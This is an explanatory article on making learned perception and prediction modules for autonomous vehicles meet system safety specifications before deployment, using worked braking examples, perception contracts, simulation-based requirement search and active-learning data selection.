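# Making learned perception and prediction modules robust before deployment to meet a safety specification

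## What does it mean to make a prediction module robust before deployment?

Autonomous systems such as driverless cars and drones use machine learning to turn sensor readings, such as camera images and laser scans, into a description of their surroundings. A learned component might estimate the distance to the next car or predict where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. The rest of the system acts on that description, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong action. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo driverless car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. Waymo wrote in its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024) that its software may have incorrectly predicted the towed vehicle's motion.

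Offline robustification is one response to such errors. Engineers change or replace the learned component before deployment until tests show that the whole system meets a stated safety requirement. The main alternative is to accept the component as it is and add protection that works while the vehicle drives.

### From sensor reading to action

The world is in a true state s, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars nearby. The system cannot access s directly. Its sensors produce an observation o, such as a camera image, and a learned function f turns the observation into an estimate of the state, ŝ = f(o). A second function g turns the estimate into an action, u = g(ŝ), such as a braking command. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, u), which depends on the old state and the action. This notation comes from *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso,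 Katz and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to study aircraft collision avoidance.

The function f denotes either a perception module, which estimates the present state, or a prediction module, which forecasts a future state. Ground truth is the value used to judge the module's output. It is the true state for a perception module and the future that actually occurs for a prediction module.

The function g is the controller, which here means everything downstream of the module, including planning. Real systems often have more than two parts. For example, *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a driving system with a neural network that forecasts the paths of other road users, a planner that samples candidate routes, and a low-level controller that computes the car's commands. If the forecaster is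 the module of interest, g consists of the planner and the low-level controller.

When the module, controller and environment run together, they form a closed loop, so an error by the module changes its next input. Corso and colleagues illustrated the effect of an error with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright using only camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the module estimates 0.4 radians, the motor still pushes in the right direction. But if the module makes an equally large error in the other direction and estimates zero, the motor does nothing, so the pendulum leans further toward a fall and the next image shows a harder situation.

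In a closed loop, a planner that keeps re-planning can also compensate for some of the module's mistakes (*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). An open-loop test compares the module's outputs with ground truth without running a planner, so it doesn't directly show which mistakes would have mattered.

### The offline problem

A safety specification is a requirement on the whole system. It can be absolute: Corso and colleagues required that their pendulum never lean more than 45 degrees. It can also be probabilistic. Deglurkar and colleagues wrote it as P(C(u) > c) < α, where C(u) is the cost of the system's output, c is the highest acceptable cost and α is a small probability that the designer chooses. If "failure" stands for any outcome worse than c, the offline problem is as follows:

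Given a controller g, find a module f such that P(failure) < α when f and g run together.

The probability is taken over the range of situations that the system will meet. The problem has a solution only if the controller is good enough. If a car would crash even with exact estimates, improving f cannot prevent the crash. Corso and colleagues chose a pendulum controller that meets the specification when perception is perfect. Engineers also need a way to turn the limit on system failures into a condition on the module's errors, and that condition is rarely as simple as high accuracy.

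Engineers do this work before deployment because ground truth is available then. A simulator records the true state, and people can label recorded drives. On the road, the system has no labels, so it usually cannot check whether an estimate is right.

Waymo's response to the Phoenix collisions is a rough example of an offline fix. Between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024, the company installed new software on all 444 affected vehicles. It described the remedy only as a new software release, so Waymo may have changed the forecaster, the planner or both.

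Making a prediction module robust includes demonstrating that the changes made to it work, because installing a change does not establish this. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether a 2025 software fix failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The case illustrates the need for a demonstration, although NHTSA has yet to determine the causes, which may have nothing to do with a learned module.

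A runtime guarantee, by contrast, leaves f unchanged and constrains the action during operation. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) develops controllers whose actions remain safe despite a limited amount of measurement error. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) pairs a monitor, which detects when perception has degraded too far, with a fallback plan that does not use the perception system. In a simulation of a taxiing aircraft, certifying safety in a new setting this way took orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining the perception network would have. *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (Matni, Pappas and Recht) proposes offline design for "known unknowns" and online monitoring for unknown ones. On that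 view, a system needs both, so improving the module does not make the monitor unnecessary.

### A car that brakes for an obstacle

A more accurate module does not necessarily make a system safer, as a simple example shows. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. The module estimates the distance to the obstacle, and the controller applies the brakes when the estimate falls to 45 m.

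Let the error be e = ŝ − s, so a positive error means the obstacle is closer than the module's estimate. The car brakes when ŝ = 45 m, when the true distance is 45 m − e. It hits the obstacle if that distance is less than 40 m, which happens when e is greater than 5 m. An error of −5 m makes the car brake at 50 m and stop 10 m short, which may annoy the passengers but harms nobody in this example.

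Suppose that the error stays fixed during any one approach and varies between approaches according to a Gaussian distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m. The 5 m margin is then 2.5 standard deviations, and the car crashes in about 0.6% of approaches, or one in 160. (The fixed error is a simplification. If the error changed independently with every camera frame, a single low estimate would trigger the brakes, and the car would tend to stop earlier.)

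We can compare this car with three variants. The first has a module that places obstacles 3 m too close on average, with the same 2 m spread around that bias. The second keeps the original module but brakes at an estimated 48 m. The third still brakes at an estimated 45 m, but its module has a spread of only 1.5 m.

| Module | Braking point | Root-mean-square error | Approaches that end in a crash | Average gap after stopping |
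|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, 2 m spread | 45 m | 2.0 m | 0.6% | 5 m |
| 3 m low, 2 m spread | 45 m | 3.6 m | 0.003% | 8 m |
| No bias, 2 m spread | 48 m | 2.0 m | 0.003% | 8 m |
| No bias, 1.5 m spread | 45 m | 1.5 m | 0.04% | 5 m |

The car with the biased module crashes about 200 times less often than the car with the original module, because an error now has to reach four standard deviations above its mean to cause a collision. An engineer who picked the module with the smallest average error would reject the biased one, because its root-mean-square error, the usual measure of accuracy, is the largest of the three at √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 m.

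The bias is a safety margin inside the module. The car that brakes at 48 m has exactly the same crash rate and average stopping gap without any retraining, so the biased module is not a better piece of engineering. Reducing the spread to 1.5 m does require a better module, and it cuts crashes by a factor of about 14 without changing where the car brakes on average. To match the 0.003% rate without moving the braking point, the spread would have to fall further, to 1.25 m.

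The smallest of these percentages is somewhat doubtful because it depends on how rare very large errors are. If the module completely failed to detect one obstacle in 10,000, those misses alone would cause crashes in 0.01% of approaches, three times the figure in the table. A longer braking distance would not prevent these crashes.

Margins also have a drawback that the example leaves out. In March 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox filed a recall because its software could brake hard for collisions that were not coming. NHTSA noted that this could raise the risk of being hit from behind. A specification that counts only frontal collisions will favor earlier and earlier braking.

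*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) chooses the margin systematically. It starts from a pre-trained obstacle detector and uses a finite set of test environments to calibrate the smallest correction to the detector's outputs that meets a user-set safety tolerance. This is offline robustification because it happens before deployment and changes what the planner receives, even though the network stays the same.

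### The same distinction in real detectors

Experiments with real perception modules have shown a similar gap between accuracy and safety. Corso and colleagues trained a network to spot other aircraft in simulated camera images, giving extra weight to situations where missing one would be most dangerous. Across 1,000 simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions fell by 37% relative to a conventionally trained network. The standard accuracy measures hardly changed. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, rose from 0.78 to 0.79, and recall, the share of aircraft detected, from 0.38 to 0.39.

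Precision held steady, so the gain seems to have come from better detection where it mattered for safety. A network can also avoid more collisions by raising the alarm more often, just as the biased module makes the car brake early, but that would probably have produced more false alarms and lowered precision. Corso and colleagues note that their method provides no safety guarantee and that the resulting system would still need testing and validation.

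*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two misplaced estimates of a truck ahead, one too near and one too far. Standard metrics score them identically, although the one that is too far is more likely to cause a crash. Across detectors tested in closed-loop driving simulation, the correlation with collision rate, in absolute value, was 0.70 for mean average precision, a common accuracy score, and 0.93 for the paper's own score, which penalizes estimates that leave the near side of an object uncovered.

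SparseDrive is a model that handles both perception and planning. When its detection part was retrained to put more weight on the side of each object that is closest to the car, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. The evaluation used recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to what the car does.

However, this training tends to shift estimated objects toward the car, which is another form of the 3 m bias. A more cautious planner might therefore have achieved some of the same improvement. Comparing the retrained model with the original model plus a larger planning margin would help show how much of the improvement comes from this shift.

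### What more data can and cannot fix

Whether the spread can be made smaller, as in the last row of the table, depends on where it comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use two examples to explain the standard distinction between sources of uncertainty. The result of a coin flip has aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, so studying past flips won't settle the next one. An English speaker may be just as uncertain whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but this uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a dictionary resolves it.

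For the braking car, random sensor noise in fog contributes aleatoric uncertainty, because collecting more foggy images would not make the next one clearer. Uncertainty about a vehicle type that rarely appears in the training data is epistemic.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding a new input can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible, as radar might in fog. Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors that arise because a model is too simple. *Position* (2025), which calls for a reassessment of uncertainty quantification, describes two schools of thought. One counts these errors as aleatoric because more data will not remove them. The other does not, because a better model would remove them.

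More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although epistemic uncertainty is often described as the part that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample. All the training data come from situation A, where every label is a fair coin flip. In situation B, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything in A. The uncertainty about the label in B is epistemic, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would have none. A single example from B removes this uncertainty completely, but no number of examples from A reduces it.

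Young also showed that if examples from B make up a small share η of the training data, the number of examples required grows in proportion to 1/η. Suppose one drive in a million includes a pickup towed backwards at an angle. A developer who collects more ordinary driving would need on the order of a million drives to learn much about such vehicles, but a handful of deliberate recordings might be enough. For retraining, then, epistemic uncertainty is best understood as uncertainty that more data can reduce, provided the data come from the right situations. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or chance that more data of the same kind cannot reduce.

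Many modules also output a measure of their own uncertainty, which can be wrong too. In 2025 Zoox recalled 270 units of software that could mispredict the movement of a vehicle approaching slowly from the side and then stopping. At speeds over 40 mph, the Zoox vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what the other vehicle would do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025).

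Deglurkar and colleagues argue that an uncertainty measure has meaning only through how the rest of the system uses it. If the braking car's module correctly reports a spread of 1 m in clear weather and 3 m in fog, but the controller brakes at 45 m regardless, the car will crash in nearly 5% of foggy approaches, as often as it would without the measure.

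## How does a safety specification for the system become a requirement on the module?

For the braking car, a short calculation gives the answer. Suppose the specification allows a crash in fewer than 0.1% of approaches. The car crashes when the error is more than 5 m. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean b and standard deviation σ, 0.1% of them are larger than b + 3.09σ, so the system meets its specification when

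b + 3.09σ < 5 m.

This inequality is a module requirement, a condition on the module's errors or uncertainty that ensures the whole system meets its safety specification. The original module, with no bias and a 2 m spread, gives 6.2 m and fails. The module that places obstacles 3 m too close gives 3.2 m, and the unbiased module with a 1.5 m spread gives 4.6 m, so both pass. Engineers can measure b and σ on labeled images, so they can check a new module without driving the car.

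Most systems are too complicated for such a formula, because the effect of an error depends on the planner, the scene and earlier errors. Researchers have derived requirements for these systems by searching in simulation, dividing the probability of failure among kinds of error, and proving which errors the controller can tolerate.

### Searching for safe modules in simulation

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, describe a module by a short list of numbers, η, which they call its performance characteristics. For the braking car, η would be the pair (b, σ). A simulator runs the whole closed loop, but instead of running a neural network it generates random errors with the characteristics η. Engineers can therefore evaluate modules that nobody has trained yet. If P_fail(η) is the probability that a simulated episode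 violates the safety specification, the module requirement is the set

I = {η | P_fail(η) < γ},

where γ is the highest acceptable probability of failure.

The obvious way to find this set is to try many values of η and run many episodes for each. Katz and colleagues did this for the camera-controlled pendulum, with the same 45-degree limit. Here η consists of the standard deviations of the errors in the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and γ is 0.1. They laid a 21 × 21 grid over the possible values and ran 10,000 episodes at each point, about 4.4 million in total. The results gave them a reference for testing faster methods.

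One faster method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth surface to noisy measurements and estimates how uncertain the surface is at every point. The method runs a batch of episodes at one grid point, updates the surface, and moves to the point that is predicted to enlarge the known safe set the most. It accepts a point only when the estimated failure probability, plus a margin for uncertainty, is below γ. In the pendulum test, with a margin corresponding to 95% confidence, the method had found most of the safe set after 5,000 episodes and had accepted no unsafe points. However, it runs the same number of episodes at every point it visits, even if a few would have been enough.

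Threshold bandits avoid this waste by running one episode at a time. The method counts the safe episodes p and the failures q at each grid point and uses them to compute a probability distribution for the failure rate. With γ = 0.1, a point with no failures needs 28 safe episodes before the probability that it belongs in the safe set reaches 95%. The method then stops testing that point and uses its remaining episodes on points that look promising or that it has barely explored. It also found most of the safe set within 5,000 episodes, with one false positive near the edge. Its drawback is that it treats every point separately, so safe episodes at one point provide no evidence about an almost identical module at a neighboring point.

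Katz and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called smoothing bandits. It still runs one episode at a time, but each point also receives a share of its neighbors' counts, and closer neighbors contribute more. For example, ten safe episodes at one point might count as seven at a neighboring point. Smoothing bandits found most of the pendulum's safe set after only about 500 episodes. After 2,000 episodes the estimate contained two false positives, which is within the error rate that 95% confidence allows.

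Sharing results can be dangerous near the boundary of the safe set, where safe episodes on one side could make an unsafe point on the other side look acceptable. The full method therefore learns from the data how far to share results around each point, and shares them over a shorter distance where the failure rate changes quickly.

The methods were also compared on camera-based aircraft collision avoidance. Here η consists of the camera's horizontal field of view and two numbers, x₀ and y₀, that determine how the chance of detecting another aircraft falls with its distance r. The chance is y₀(1 − r/x₀) between 200 and 1,000 m and zero outside that range. With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000 m, for example, the system detects an aircraft 500 m away 75% of the time. The specification required that fewer than 30% of encounters result in a near mid-air collision.

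The reference grid had 21 × 21 × 8 points and took 35 million simulated encounters. On both tasks, smoothing bandits needed the fewest episodes to find the safe set, and at least 95% of the points they accepted were truly safe. The Gaussian process did worse whichever batch size it used. With 100 episodes per batch, its measurements were too noisy to classify the points near the boundary, so it left out many safe ones, and with 5,000 it was slow.

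Failure limits of 10% and 30% are far looser than a real vehicle would need, and tighter limits require more episodes. If γ were 0.001, a threshold bandit would need nearly 3,000 episodes instead of 28 to accept a point with no failures. Each extra entry in η also multiplies the number of grid points, which gives engineers a reason to keep the description short even if the module's real errors are complicated.

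### From a confusion matrix to a probability

In a simple enough system, a calculation can replace the simulation. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter that builds on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021 and 2023), uses confusion matrices to compute the probability that a system meets its specification. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often a detector gives each label to each type of object. Developers usually have one already, because they use it to compute precision and recall.

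In the chapter's example, a car approaches a crosswalk on a road divided into cells. The car must stop just before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. At each step the detector labels what is at the crosswalk, and the controller chooses a speed based on the label. The confusion matrix gives the probability of each label, and therefore of each possible next position and speed. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Existing software can then compute the probability that the car obeys the specification for the whole approach.

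Badithela and colleagues used this method to compare detectors with different precision and recall. Developers of driving systems often favor high recall because missing a pedestrian seems worse than a false alarm. But high recall also makes the car more likely to stop when there is no pedestrian. If the specification counts unnecessary stops as violations, as this one does, the detector with the highest recall is not always the best. An engineer could turn the calculation into a module requirement by accepting only the combinations of precision and recall that make the probability of satisfying the specification high enough.

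The matrix should also match the information the planner uses. The chapter evaluates a laser-based detector on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. Within 10 m of the car, the detector labeled 1,849 of 2,907 pedestrians correctly, or 64%. But a planner that stops for any pedestrian doesn't need the number of pedestrians. When pedestrians were the only objects within that distance, the detector correctly reported "pedestrians and nothing else" in 373 of 520 cases, or 72%. The second count can be too generous, because a case still counts as correct if the detector finds a pedestrian on the left of the car but misses one on the right. Badithela and colleagues therefore also counted separately for car-width patches of road, which lowered the score.

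A more serious problem is that the Markov chain assumes the detector's errors are independent from one look at the crosswalk to the next. Suppose a detector misses 36% of pedestrians and the car needs only one correct detection in five looks. If the misses are independent, all five looks fail 0.6% of the time (0.36⁵). If the detector misses the same pedestrians on every look, perhaps because of dark clothing, all five fail 36% of the time, even though the confusion matrix is the same. The chapter leaves tracking errors across frames to future work.

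### Dividing the probability of failure among errors

Neither the confusion matrix nor the characteristics in the pendulum and aircraft tests include the uncertainty that a module reports about its own output. Deglurkar and colleagues derived a requirement that does. They start with the system specification P(C(u) > c) < α, where C(u) is again the cost of the system's output. They then introduce two variables:

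- l encodes the module's reported uncertainty and its actual error, for example "large error, flagged as uncertain".
- z is the type of scene, for example "another car is nearby".

The law of total probability splits the chance of failure among all combinations of the two:

P(C(u) > c) = Σ P(C(u) > c | l, z) P(l | z) P(z),

where the sum runs over every l and z. Combining this with the specification gives the requirement:

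Σ P(C(u) > c | l, z) P(l | z) P(z) < α.

P(z) is how often scenes of type z occur, which engineers can estimate from representative driving data. P(C(u) > c | l, z) is how often the system fails when the module produces an output of type l in such a scene. Engineers can estimate it by running the controller on recorded or simulated inputs. Once they have both estimates, the inequality limits the remaining factor, P(l | z), which is how often the module produces each type of output in a given type of scene.

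In a made-up example with a single type of scene, let α be 0.01. The module's error is small 90% of the time, and the system then fails with probability 0.001. The error is large the other 10% of the time. If the module flags a large error as uncertain, the controller slows down and the system fails with probability 0.02. If the module doesn't flag it, the system fails with probability 0.20. The table compares a module that flags half of its large errors with one that flags 70% of them.

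| Module output | Probability of failure | Share of outputs, half flagged | Contribution | Share of outputs, 70% flagged | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small error | 0.001 | 90% | 0.0009 | 90% | 0.0009 |
| Large error, flagged | 0.02 | 5% | 0.0010 | 7% | 0.0014 |
| Large error, not flagged | 0.20 | 5% | 0.0100 | 3% | 0.0060 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.0119 | 100% | 0.0083 |

The first module fails the requirement and the second passes, although both make large errors equally often. To pass at its current error rate, the first module would have to flag at least 61% of its large errors. It could also pass while flagging only half of them if it cut large errors from 10% to 8% of its outputs. Developers can choose whichever improvement is easier.

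In the example, a module that flags everything passes easily, with a total of 0.0029, if flagging a small error does no harm. But the car would then drive slowly all the time. A safety specification doesn't rule this out, so engineers need another specification for how well the car drives.

Deglurkar and colleagues found this conflict in their driving system. They used 12,452 data points from nuScenes and sorted them by whether the nearest road user was within 5 m and whether the forecast of its path had a large error. They then kept each forecast fixed, replaced its uncertainty with different values between 0 and 1, and recorded how the planner and low-level controller responded. One version of the planner keeps further away from other road users when uncertainty is higher. With this version, high uncertainty made unsafe plans less common but poor driving more common, because the car neglected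 its lane and its destination. A forecaster that is often uncertain can therefore meet the safety requirement but fail the requirement for good driving.

Another version of the planner was meant to rely less on the forecast and stay in its lane when uncertainty is high. It generally worked best when the uncertainty, σ, was about 0.5, and the planner's formula explains much of this. The formula multiplies the collision penalty by σ and divides the penalty for leaving the lane by 1 − σ. The weight on lane-keeping relative to avoiding collisions is therefore proportional to 1/(σ(1 − σ)), which is smallest at σ = 0.5. When the forecaster is confident and correct, this planner puts less relative weight on avoiding collisions. A requirement derived from this planner would favor forecasters that report uncertainty near 0.5, whether or not they are accurate, so it would be better to fix the planner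 first.

The other system warns pilots about vehicles on the runway before landing. A detector finds possible vehicles in images from the aircraft's cameras and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker links the detections over time and estimates the probability that each object is really there. Here l is the detector's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. If it's 90% confident in a group of detections but only 60% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 0.3. The analysis doesn't distinguish between types of scene.

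Deglurkar and colleagues tested three trackers on 12 landing scenarios and counted a failure when a tracker's probability was off by more than 0.4. Failures became more common for all three as the detector's calibration error grew, most steeply for the simplest tracker, which uses each confidence score directly. The other two use the mean and variance of recent scores, so they can tolerate a less well calibrated detector. A developer whose detector fails its requirement could therefore replace the tracker instead of retraining the detector.

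These case studies estimate how often each type of output leads to failure, but they set no value for α and don't pass or fail any module. They also evaluate the system's output one pass at a time, so α limits the probability of failure per decision. A driving system makes many decisions per trip, so the limit per decision must be much lower than the limit for the whole trip.

### Proving which errors are tolerable

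A perception contract replaces these probabilities with a strict rule. For every true state s, it specifies a set M(s) of estimates that the module may output. Two properties make the contract useful:

- **Conformance** means that the module obeys the contract: in every state s, its estimate ŝ is in M(s).
- **Correctness** means that the contract is strict enough: every estimate in M(s) leads to an action that keeps the system safe.

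To show that a contract is correct, engineers first find an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves when perception is perfect. The contract is correct if, from any state s in the invariant, acting on any estimate in M(s) leads to a state that is also in the invariant. A system that starts in the invariant and has a conforming module therefore never leaves it.

The allowed error can depend on the state. For the braking car, a contract could allow any estimate while the obstacle is 100 m away, because braking early is harmless and there is still time to brake later. In the last frame before the true distance falls to 40 m, the contract would require an estimate of 45 m or less, so that the car brakes in time. A car in the middle of its lane can also tolerate larger errors than one at the edge.

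Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) proved in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that conformance and correctness together make the system safe, provided that the mathematical model of the car and its surroundings covers everything they can do in reality. Software can check correctness because it involves only the controller and the model. But no formula describes every image that a camera might record in a given state, so engineers can only test the module for conformance on images with known ground truth. Because this testing needs ground truth, a car cannot check conformance on the road.

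An earlier version of the idea shows how hard it is to find a contract that a real module satisfies. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated electric car that stays in its lane using LaneNet, a neural network that detects lane markings. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell, they fitted a line to LaneNet's typical output and allowed estimates as far from that line as safety permitted. Even with the finest division, into 160 cells, only a few cells had more than 90% of LaneNet's outputs within the allowed set. They warned against reading such a percentage as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled the test states uniformly and a real car would not visit them equally often.

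Astorga and colleagues returned to the same car with more flexible contracts and a less demanding invariant. In their study, the car must stay within 2 m of the lane's center. The original invariant required that a combined measure of the car's distance from the center and its heading error never increase. This is too strict when the car is almost centered. If the car is slightly right of center and LaneNet places it slightly left, the controller steers further right and breaks the invariant, although the car is in no danger. The relaxed invariant allows the measure to increase as long as it stays below a small threshold.

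The program builds each contract by trial and error. A learning algorithm proposes a rule that includes LaneNet's safe estimates, and a solver searches for an estimate that the rule allows but breaks the invariant. If the solver finds one, the learning algorithm proposes a new rule that excludes it.

Astorga and colleagues divided their training data of 24,144 simulated images into 40 regions by position and heading. Every estimate preserved the relaxed invariant in 30 regions, but some estimates in the other ten did not. LaneNet often fails when the car is near the edge of the road and facing away from the center, and the controller can then steer the car off the road. The program found contracts for all 40 regions when the contracts could refer to both the true state and the estimate, and the car's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s. The contracts in the ten unsafe regions include only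 LaneNet's safe estimates, so LaneNet does not conform to them. This helps with offline robustification by identifying the situations in which the module needs to improve.

They then tested contracts for the relaxed invariant on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. The contracts correctly separated safe estimates from unsafe ones 99.9% of the time in the safe regions and 89% in the unsafe regions. These figures measure how well the contracts generalize, not how often LaneNet conforms to them.

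Two details weaken the guarantee. The solver sometimes returned only false alarms, meaning estimates that the contract already excluded. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract in these cases, while acknowledging that they had not technically proved it safe. The guarantee also requires the module to satisfy the contract in every frame. The simulated car updates its steering 20 times a second, so a module that satisfied the contract in 99.9% of frames would violate it about once every 50 seconds. Most of these violations might be harmless, but the proof no longer applies after the first one.

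A contract can also be stricter than necessary. The program looks for a simple rule that includes the current module's safe estimates, not for the largest possible set of safe estimates. A retrained module could therefore violate the old contract and still be safe. Before rejecting it, engineers should try to find a new contract that it satisfies.

### Testing what the requirement leaves out

All of these requirements depend on how engineers describe errors. For example, the requirement b + 3.09σ < 5 m doesn't cover obstacles that the module misses completely. If the unbiased module with a 1.5 m spread missed one obstacle in 1,000, it would still meet the requirement, but the car would crash in about 0.14% of approaches, which is above the limit of 0.1%. Adding the miss rate to the description would fix this problem, but only if engineers anticipate this kind of error.

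The inequality of Deglurkar and colleagues can give a wrong result in a similar way after developers retrain the module. In the worked example, unflagged large errors led to failure 20% of the time. Suppose this is an average over two equally common kinds of error, where placing an obstacle too far away causes failure 40% of the time and placing it too close never does. For flagged large errors, suppose the corresponding rates are 4% and zero. A retrained module might make large errors just as often and flag the same 70% of them, but always place the obstacle too far away. The total calculated from the old failure probabilities would still be 0.0083, which passes, although the true total would be 0.0157, which fails. Engineers therefore have to estimate these probabilities again after retraining, or separate the two directions of error in l.

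Limited data can also change whether a module passes. Suppose the 0.02 failure rate for flagged large errors came from two failures in 100 trials. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, and the module with 70% flagging would not meet the requirement if the rate were above 4.4%. Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement is approximate because it relies on data, and suggest that future versions account for the uncertainty in each estimate.

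Contracts need less data on failure rates, but they rely on a model of the vehicle. The lane-keeping proof assumes a simple model of steering, a straight road and speeds of at most 3 m/s (about 11 km/h). A car that skids could leave the invariant even if every estimate conforms. The evidence for conformance comes from simulated images, so it shows little about how LaneNet would perform with a real camera.

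One way to test a description is to run the real module in the closed loop and compare the results with the prediction. Katz and colleagues did this for two aircraft-detection networks in 200 simulated encounters. They had deliberately chosen values of x₀ and y₀ that understate how often each network detects other aircraft. As they expected, the simplified descriptions were conservative in this test, leading to more near mid-air collisions than the networks did. The descriptions also preserved the difference in safety between the two networks. However, the networks and their descriptions ran in the same simulator, so the comparison could not reveal errors in the simulator.

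## Which data should the module be retrained on?

When a module fails to meet its requirement, engineers usually retrain it on more data. But test cars record far more driving than people can label, and most recordings show situations the module already handles well.

Engineers can look for valuable training data among recordings for which the module's outputs are uncertain. They can also search a simulator for situations in which the module makes mistakes or the whole system fails.

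### Selecting data by disagreement

One way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, meaning several copies of the module that start from different random points. The copies usually give similar answers in situations that the training data cover well, and they are more likely to differ where the data are consistent with more than one answer.

For a module that outputs probabilities, the disagreement about an input x is

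D(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It ranges from zero bits for a certain answer to one bit for a coin flip.

The table shows three cases in which two models estimate the probability that a parked car will pull out.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
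|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy of the average is the same in the first two cases, so it cannot show which is more worth labeling. In the first case, at least one model must be wrong, and labels for such cases will help show which. In the second, both models give each outcome a probability of one half. If they are right, the outcome is random and more data would not help. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) uses the second case to show that a prediction can have a full bit of entropy without any disagreement between models.

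Researchers call this score BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It isolates the uncertainty that a new label can reduce, as *BALD-SAM* (2026) explains. BALD builds on query by committee, an older method that trains several simple models and labels the examples on which they disagree most. *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection* (2025) traces that method to Seung.

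An ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute to train as a single model. Monte Carlo dropout takes less because it uses one network, running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. But Beluch and colleagues found that ensembles give better uncertainty estimates, according to *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025).

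If the module estimates a distance, engineers can use variance instead of entropy. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the models' own variances plus the variance of their means, and only the second part measures disagreement. In fog, two models might both estimate 45 m with a standard deviation of 3 m. The total variance is then 9 m², none of it from disagreement. For an unfamiliar trailer, they might estimate 42 m and 48 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. The total is then 10 m², of which 9 m² comes from disagreement.

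### How well disagreement works in driving and robotics

Choosing data by ensemble disagreement can waste labeling effort. In *IDEAL-M3D*, Meier, Günther and colleagues (2025) chose individual objects to label, rather than whole images, for detectors that estimate the position and size of objects in three dimensions from a single camera image. Methods based on uncertainty, including ensemble disagreement, kept choosing distant objects, and labeling these did little to improve accuracy.

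Geometry probably explains part of this. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the car ahead is 1.5 m tall. The car is 75 pixels tall in the image at 20 m and about 19 at 80 m. If a model underestimates the height by one pixel, it places the car about 0.3 m too far away at 20 m and about 4.5 m too far at 80 m. Two models' distance estimates for a distant car can therefore differ by several meters even if their estimates of its height in the image are nearly the same.

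Meier and colleagues chose objects for diversity instead. Their method represents each object by a list of features and repeatedly selects the unlabeled object whose features are furthest from those of any labeled object. It still uses an ensemble, but only to produce several descriptions of each object. On KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector trained with 60% of the labels matched one trained with all of them. On Waymo's dataset, 25% of the labels gave more than 95% of the performance achieved with all of them.

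These results concern accuracy. Whether distant objects matter for safety depends on the controller. The braking car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so an error about an obstacle 80 m away is harmless if the module corrects it in time. From 30 m/s it needs 90 m, so the same error could cause a crash.

Two other recent experiments had better results, but neither shows that disagreement makes a perception module safer:

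- *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared a conventional network with a random-set network, which can assign probability to groups of classes, while using uncertainty to choose new labels. The random-set network pulled ahead once 45% of the data had labels. However, this is a comparison between two networks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the data well.
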